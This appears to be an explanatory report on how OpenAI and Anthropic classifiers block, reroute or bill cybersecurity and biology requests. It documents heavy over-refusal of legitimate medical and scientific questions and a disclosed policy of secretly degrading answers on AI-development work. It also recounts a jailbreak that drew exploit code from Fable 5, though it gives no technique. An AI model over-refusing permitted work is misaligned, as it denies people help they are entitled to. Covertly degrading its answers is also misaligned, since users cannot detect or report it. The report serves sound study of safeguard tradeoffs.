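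Many people may use a model through a single developer's account. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

In its GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and said the enforcement would probably flag some important and valuable security work. A flag on an account can harm a researcher much more than one refused message.

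### What Astra refuses by default

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and even work that did not appear directly related to security. OpenAI expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at first.

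OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the standard version could review code for security flaws and patch them, but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits. These are programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders write them to decide which flaws to fix first and to check whether a patch works, so the refusal affects an ordinary part of their job.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a similar drawback when it tested the biology safeguards. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it failed to answer also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include the main model's own refusals, so the classifiers are not responsible for all of the increase.

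### Verified access and its costs

OpenAI's remedy for security professionals is verified access. The company launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex and now offers it through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue, the version for Astra, has less restrictive safeguards. OpenAI measured how often models completed several kinds of security task with and without Daybreak Blue.

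| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws. It fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which were presumably outside the programme's purpose. Verified users therefore get much more help, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

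Verification works because it supplies information that the text lacks. A request for an exploit, like the agent messages in Xiao's experiment, can be permitted or forbidden depending on facts outside the text, and the sender's identity is at least some evidence of which it is.

Verification also changes how likely a flagged request is to be malicious. Suppose 10% of the unverified people who ask for a certain kind of exploit are malicious, compared with 0.1% of verified professionals. A monitor with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of 31% on the first group and 0.4% on the second. Applying the same blocking rule to verified users would stop about 250 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

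The burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Individuals have to prove their identity, and organisations have to apply for their teams. Members must also turn on stronger account security or return to standard access, which is sensible because a stolen verified account would be especially valuable to an attacker, a risk OpenAI includes in its planning. The company also restricts access for organisations and places it considers high-risk, which may exclude honest researchers there.

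Some defenders also had to wait for access, because Astra's advanced security features went first to a small group of testers and OpenAI planned to expand Daybreak Blue in phases. While they waited, they could use Astra to patch a flaw but not to demonstrate it. The equivalent programme for biology accepts only organisations, so an independent biologist cannot join alone.

Passing an identity check seems worthwhile for someone who tests systems for a living, because it raises the completion rate on exploits from 2.4% to 92%. It makes much less sense for a programmer who triggers the filter once while repairing a website. Hardly anyone will apply to a security programme to get one answer, so that programmer needs a classifier with fewer false positives.

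## The launch of Claude Fable 5: flagged requests go to a weaker model

OpenAI stopped rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a weaker model in March 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic made the same approach central to the launch of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model it had offered to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead.

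### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. At launch, Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, and it came without the cybersecurity classifiers. Fable 5 went to everyone and had the full set. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, the new classifiers cover four areas:

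- Cybersecurity: writing exploits, and also other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- Biology and chemistry: most requests in either subject.
- Distillation: attempts to copy the model's abilities.
- Frontier AI development: a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train very large models or designing chips for them.

The restriction on biology and chemistry is the broadest for ordinary users. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. It said it went further because it was worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models. The same ability might help someone design a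 dangerous virus. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "overly broad" and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

Fallback makes such a broad restriction easier to tolerate, because a harmless user whose request is flagged gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging. Wrongly flagged users still lose out, since Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 and customers were paying for the better model.

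### Apps switch models, the API refuses

In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic by default, and a notice shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is often still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

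A developer who calls Fable through the API gets a refusal when a request is flagged, unless the request includes an instruction to fall back to Opus. Developers can't turn on fallback for a whole account. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells them to include the instruction in every request, and warns that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave it out. If an application runs several agents, only the agent that receives the refusal moves to Opus.

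When a request is flagged, a student using the app therefore gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, while a customer of a small company gets no answer if the company's developer forgot the instruction.

A single flagged passage can also keep a long conversation on the weaker model. For developers who use its automatic fallback, Anthropic records which model took over a conversation and sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifiers would probably block again.

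As of December 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests about biology and AI development to the newer Opus 5 but still sent those about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is too capable at cyberattacks.

### Flags from text nobody typed

Fable's classifiers screen files, search results and memory as well as the user's message, because harmful material can arrive through any of them. Suppose a hospital administrator asks for a summary of a folder of meeting papers, and one attachment describes a virology experiment. The classifier may flag the whole request, even though the administrator's message has nothing to do with viruses. Removing the attachment might prevent the flag, but rewording the message would not.

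Agents have this problem more often because they gather new material as they work. The bioinformatics company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, a successor, on biological data analysis in September 2026. On most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. By then, the median run had executed four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell measurements.

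LatchBio suggests that the model had read the raw data before the block. That fits how the classifiers work, but it doesn't prove that the data caused the refusals. The model's own analysis could have triggered them, and runs that finished normally may have opened the same kind of file just as often. Either way, a developer can't predict from the typed request whether the job will finish, so LatchBio recommends turning on fallback to avoid losing the work.

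### Hidden limits on AI development work

At launch, Fable 5 answered requests about frontier AI development rather than refusing them or switching models, but the system deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the system card passage that disclosed this, which Anthropic later replaced. The methods for degrading answers included rewriting the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and making small changes to its weights. Early prototypes of these safeguards had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

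Anthropic restricted this work because it did not want to speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It hid the restriction for a separate reason, which it explained in a statement to developers quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

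The argument is reasonable but limited. Someone who sees every block can work out roughly where the boundary is, so the developer has to set it well outside the material it wants to protect. Hiding the blocks lets the developer set a tighter boundary and flag fewer harmless requests.

But the few people it caught by mistake would have been much worse off. A researcher who got a degraded answer might conclude that their idea was bad, or waste a week on faulty code. Users also couldn't have reported false positives they didn't know about, so only Anthropic's measurements could have supported the claim that there were very few.

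*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports stronger versions of the objection. Critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the safeguards visible addresses Lambert and Ball's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's.

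Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If that traffic came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount, the safeguards would have degraded about 30% of their requests. Organisations that build large models probably send far more than average, so the true share would have been lower, but it could still have been a serious nuisance to them.

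The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised that within the week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, just as flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity did, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. That seems a good tradeoff, because although a few more people get a weaker answer, they know about it and can try another model or complain.

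### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts every session in which a classifier fired, so it is not a false-positive rate. Those sessions could include users planning an attack, asking a harmless question about a restricted subject, or doing something unrelated that the classifier flagged by mistake.

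Harmful requests are rare, so most of those sessions probably belonged to harmless users. Many of the flags would still have been correct under Anthropic's rules. If the rules restrict most of biology, a classifier that flags a student's homework on cell division is working as intended. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The false-positive rate could therefore look quite low even though many harmless people lost access.

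A session can also contain many requests. If sessions have 20 requests each, and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions will have at least one fallback. Comparing Fable's 5% with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's narrower weapons classifiers flagged on Sonnet 4.5 therefore doesn't show that Fable blocked 100 times as much.

The average also hides large differences between fields. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology and the classifiers divert every one of them, along with 0.5% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be about 4.5%, so Anthropic's statement would be true even though Fable never answered a biology question. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

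### How often independent testers hit the classifiers

Fallback rates in benchmark tests varied by field. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most of the tasks that triggered fallback were science questions. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the rate was only 2%.

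Three other sources cover more specialised tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of refusals on eight medical and biological benchmarks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, developed with more than 250 industry experts, in which agents carry out long professional tasks in 55 fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares how several testers dealt with the refusals. The GPQA Diamond range below is calculated from two scores in that article.

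| Test | Subject | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten mixed benchmarks | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 9% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing questions | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding on the command line | 21% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 38–44% |
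| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99% |

None of these tests represents ordinary traffic, and the high rates in the lower rows are compatible with an average below 5%. But the tests show that this average would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to choose Fable for science.

### Two ways to score a refusal

A tester has to decide how to handle the model's refusals. Turning on fallback and scoring whatever answer comes back measures the service an app user gets. Counting each refusal as a failure measures what a developer gets from the API without fallback.

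The testing company Vals AI scored Fable both ways. Fable's overall index score hardly changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But its score on GPQA Diamond dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it went from second place to 94th.

The 55.56% score is a poor measure of how much science Fable knows. The scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Fable must have refused at least that many, but no more than 44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. It was right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer.

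The same two scores show how well fallback can work. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5 on this benchmark. Compared with that score, Fable appears to have lost about one percentage point with fallback and nearly 40 without it, though the testers and settings differed. Users lose very little when a question that Opus can already answer is diverted to it.

Fallback matters more when the stronger model has an advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable fell back in 20.9% of attempts. If Mythos's 5.3-point lead over Opus had been spread evenly across the tasks, diverting that share of attempts would have lowered Fable's score by about 1.1 points, but Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos. The classifiers may have diverted the tasks on which the stronger model helped most, or changing models partway through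 may have caused extra failures. With 89 tasks and five attempts at each, some of the difference could also be chance.

Anthropic did not publish a separate Fable score for ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the basic task. Anthropic also requires all Fable customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable because it did not want Anthropic to keep its private questions.

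### Why diverted tasks need their own comparison

Some testers tried to separate Fable's results from Opus's by scoring only the tasks that Fable had completed itself. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of those tasks, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks in which Opus took over. These are different sets of tasks, so the 5.2-point difference may not show how much fallback lowered the pass rate.

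However, the classifiers diverted tasks by subject, not at random, and tasks in some subjects may be harder than in others. Fable might have scored lower on the diverted tasks than on the rest even without the classifiers. Opus also sometimes took over a task partway through, so its result depended partly on what Fable had already done.

GPT-5.5, a third model that attempted every task, can help separate these explanations. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed itself and 24.0% of all the tasks. It must therefore have done slightly better on the diverted tasks, so they were probably not harder in general. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable completed itself, close to the 17.6% on the diverted ones. Most of Fable's lower score on the diverted tasks therefore probably comes from the weaker model.

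It is unclear how many tasks Opus took over, because the reported figures are inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. But with pass rates of 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.8% on the rest, the overall rate would be the reported 22.0% only if about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals differently or left some tasks out of the pass rates.

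Okonkwo and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. On MedQA, Fable answered 1,051 of 1,273 questions and got 96.6% of them right, and the researchers compared this with GPT-5's 96.0% on all 1,273. Many of the questions Fable refused were easy. Of the 258 it refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. GPT-5's accuracy on the 1,051 questions Fable answered could have been anywhere from 95% to 99%, so the results do not establish which model is better at medicine.

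### Which medical questions Fable refused

The same study is much stronger evidence of over-blocking, because its questions come from medical exams and published research and would be of little use in making a weapon. Fable refused 20% of questions about the findings of medical papers and 42% of questions about images of diseased tissue. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on any text benchmark.

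Most of the MedQA questions that were refused were about basic science. First-stage licensing questions, which cover subjects such as physiology, made up 92% of the refused questions but 45% of the answered ones. This matches the launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues, which says that the biology classifier flags questions about laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms. A question that begins with a patient in a clinic can still be about a molecular mechanism, such as how a drug binds to a receptor.

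On RareBench, where a model has to suggest likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The researchers suspected that the prompt caused the refusals by giving the model the role of a clinical decision system. They retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt, and Fable still refused 1,011.

The source of the cases mattered more. Fable refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% from another, in which the cases it answered were mainly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues report these rates for the first prompt, but the refusals across the four collections add up to 1,011, so the rates must be for the second. Even within one collection, Fable answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused a third.

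The researchers used the API, where fallback is off unless the developer asks for it, so none of their refused requests went to Opus 4.8. They mistakenly took this as a conflict with Anthropic's description of the launch. In the app, a medical student would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, which scored 95.0% on MedQA. The study predates the new version of the biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August.

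Tests of Fable 5.1 in September suggest that diversions remained common but lowered coding scores less. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench attempts, or 9%, needed a fallback model. Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 in June was 21%, although the two companies ran the benchmark differently. Counting the 23 attempts as failures reduced Fable 5.1's score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 attempts, so the fallback models completed 16 of the 23.

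### Charging for blocked requests

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. By September 2026 it had started charging for some of them. The category of the refusal now decides whether the customer pays:

| Category of refusal | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Yes |
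| Extracting the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If refusals are free, an attacker can keep testing the classifiers without paying. But the charge also bills innocent customers whose requests are wrongly refused, so Anthropic limited it to the categories where it measures few false positives.

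This implies that the cybersecurity classifier still makes more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this when it tells users to "expect high fallback rates" even though Fable can help with routine security work. OpenAI's two-stage system also had lower recall in cybersecurity than in its other subject.

Anthropic has not published rates for these categories, and its two descriptions of them differ. Its help page refers to the lowest false-positive rates, and its developer documentation to "low volumes of false positives". A classifier that rarely flags anything can easily meet either standard. If the AI development classifier flags 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for the hidden version, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.03% even if every flag is a mistake. A customer billed for a refusal would want to know the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct,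 which Anthropic has not published.

Biology's place on the billed list is surprising given the results on medical exams, though the August update probably removed many of the worst errors. The definition of an error also matters, because Anthropic still restricts much of dual-use biology, including drug design, and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. When the classifier flags a request from a chemist working on a cancer drug, Anthropic may well count the flag as correct. The chemist then pays for the refusal, and pays again if Opus answers.

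The charge for a blocked request depends on its length. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a government. A single blocked request with 200,000 tokens of documents would cost $2, or less if Anthropic had already stored part of the text from an earlier turn. Customers who send long documents therefore pay the most per refusal, and they are also the most likely to trigger a classifier with text they didn't type.

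## Moving the boundary of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers

Many of the blocks that annoyed Fable 5's first users were deliberate, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to flag some requests it believed were harmless. Over the following months, it adjusted how many of these requests the classifiers flagged. It tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June after a bypass, loosened the biology classifier in August, and then loosened the cybersecurity classifier with the next version of the model.

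### The safety margin

The safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifier.

Suppose a classifier gives a routine debugging question a score of 0.25, a search for well-known software flaws 0.45, and a request to write an exploit 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 would block only the exploit request. The developer instead chooses 0.40, which also blocks the search, though the developer doesn't consider it dangerous.

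Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.25. The exploit request drops to 0.55, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.60 but not one of 0.40. The search for well-known flaws drops to 0.20 and gets through. With the threshold at 0.40, the attacker gains only the search, which the developer would have been fairly happy to allow.

Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the user one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets them a whole class of it. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones.

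For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch. It says the underlying model, which it also sells as Mythos 5, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a harmful request that the classifier missed could do more damage than before. Anthropic also wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely without waiting for a more accurate classifier.

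### Four classes of cybersecurity use

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four classes of request that it trains the cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
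| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as methods of evading antivirus software. High-risk dual use covers what professionals do when a company pays them to test its defences, including breaking in and moving from one machine to another.

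OpenAI and Anthropic classify some cybersecurity activities differently. OpenAI treats stealing passwords as a harmful action, while Anthropic treats it as high-risk dual use. OpenAI treats large-scale scanning as high-risk dual use, while Anthropic treats scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk dual use. A security tester who uses both services may therefore get different results for the same request.

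Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to fix them, but it wanted to block the discovery of harder ones that only its own model could find. It is hard to see how a classifier could apply this rule to an input. Two programmers can send the same request to check their code, one with a simple mistake in it and the other with a flaw that every expert has missed, and nobody knows which is which until the model has examined the code. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it would still need some idea of what other models can do.

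That comparison also changes over time. As other companies release stronger models, several models can find flaws that only Fable could find before, so the same request can move from high-risk to low-risk.

These classifiers don't cover some activities that sound like hacking, including cheating in games, web scraping and most fraud, though separate classifiers cover some of them. Anthropic also doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity jailbreak, since the company publishes those prompts itself.

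### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Around that time, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Using this bypass, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took the finding to the US government on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally, and that officials were also worried about unauthorised access from China.

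Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter containing an export-control directive. A US official told Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

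The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. that day.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

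Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The tradeoff was more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic never meant to block this work, and its table lists debugging as benign. The announcement doesn't give the rate of these extra errors, but even a small one could be a nuisance. If the change wrongly flagged one more request in 1,000, a coding agent that sends 200 requests in an afternoon would have about an 18% chance of at least one extra interruption.

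### Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor

Anthropic's defence was that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, also described them as few, minor and already known.

Anthropic tested this more thoroughly over the next two weeks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

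Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders need from any AI model. A source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed and told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

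Several models could find the vulnerabilities in the report, which is good evidence that these particular answers did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because it doesn't show whether the same method would also have worked on flaws that only Fable can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest model, but it describes no test on harder targets.

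The word "minor" also doesn't fit the exploit demonstration well. The classes that Anthropic published in July put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which is beyond the safety margin. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak can still include the demonstration, because it allows for occasional intrusions into ambiguous requests, but "minor" then covers more than requests that are very probably harmless.

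If the bypass could reach only easy vulnerabilities, the retrained classifier protects very little, because it sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The retraining makes more sense as a precaution against something worse, or as a way to satisfy the government.

Anthropic had made a similar argument against another jailbreak claim just after the launch. It told SecurityWeek that the outputs contained only publicly available information (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

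Anthropic also objected more broadly to the standard for a recall, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses and that recalling models because of one would stop nearly all new releases. This is probably true, and it's a good reason to ask how serious a particular bypass is, but there was no agreed way to measure that.

### What a 99% block rate shows about other techniques

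The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. It is reassuring about people who copy Amazon's method. If 1% of attempts got through independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but Anthropic says the rare leaks aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company's monitoring should also flag someone who triggers the classifier that many times.

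The figure shows very little about unknown techniques, because a classifier can score well on the kind of input it was trained on and poorly on other kinds. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed most of the indirect requests that mattered until Karne retrained it on data that included indirect wording.

A more useful test would leave whole techniques out of the training data. With ten known techniques, the developer could train the classifier on nine, measure its recall on the tenth, and repeat this until each has been left out once. The results would probably still overstate recall against a real attacker, who can try different approaches against the finished classifier and keep whatever works best.

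Outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Their results are better evidence about unknown methods, because the testers were free to invent their own. They found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon reported a narrower bypass two days after the launch. Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, which should uncover more unknown techniques.

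The extra false positives suggest that the classifier learned a broader pattern than the exact method in the report, so it might also catch similar methods. But it might equally have learned to flag ordinary code.

### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic says waiting for such a classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

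Legitimate and harmful requests can be very similar. Captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came from research that isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with the same work might come from a drug company or a poisoner, and Anthropic worries that a capable attacker would know how to sound like the drug company.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The work took several weeks:

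1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the harmless uses in much more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them.
4. It checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable should now usually answer people who ask about their symptoms or lab results, as well as students and many doctors. The update was meant to let through questions like the nursing student's about a high white-cell count.

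Virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug development remain blocked, so Fable is still of little use to professional biologists.

If the new classifier still blocks everything that the rules restrict, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. That is a lot of over-blocking, though Anthropic had warned users to expect it.

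The condition in that calculation matters because some of the missing 85% could be harmful requests that the new classifier lets through. Anthropic did not publish a recall figure for either version, and "generally" is imprecise for a subject in which the company fears a catastrophe. The old classifier blocked almost all biology, including almost all harmful biology, so the new one's recall could hardly be higher and is lower by an unknown amount.

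The drop in recall may be very small. Anthropic retrained the classifier on better examples, which can push the scores of harmless and harmful requests further apart. Raising the old classifier's threshold would have risked letting more harmful requests through. If the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one with 15% as many flags, its precision is nearly seven times as high. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without recall figures for both versions on the same test set.

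In its later announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is correct, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less than 85%, because requests from professional researchers still trigger the classifier.

### Fable 5.1 and the search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the next change to the cybersecurity boundary. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits for them. Only a few months earlier, a report that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities was one reason the model was withdrawn.

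Anthropic announced that programmers who use Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. These measures differ because some interruptions are correct under the company's rules.

Part of the improvement comes from changing the rules. Suppose the old safeguards interrupted programmers 100 times, and 50 of those interruptions were for vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows. Those 50 would disappear even if the classifier had not improved, and it would have to avoid only ten of the remaining 50 to reach a 60% reduction. Programmers benefit either way, but changing the rules gives up some protection, and improving the classifier may not.

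Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs still go to the weaker Opus models. The restriction on compiled programs seems sensible because a program's owner normally has its source code. Someone who has only the compiled version is more likely to be examining another company's software, although plenty of honest researchers do that too.

Anthropic tested the new safeguards itself and hired two outside organisations to test them as well. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a term from a scale it had proposed after the June shutdown.

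### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether one bypass justified withdrawing a model, and they had no shared measure of its severity. Anthropic is now drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

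A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It greatly speeds up even experts | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
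| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows a lot about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models.

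The scores add up to a provisional level. If each point stands for a several-fold increase, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, which suits a risk that depends on all of them together. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new creates no extra risk, however easy it is to use, so if the capability gain is zero, the draft rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without further scoring.

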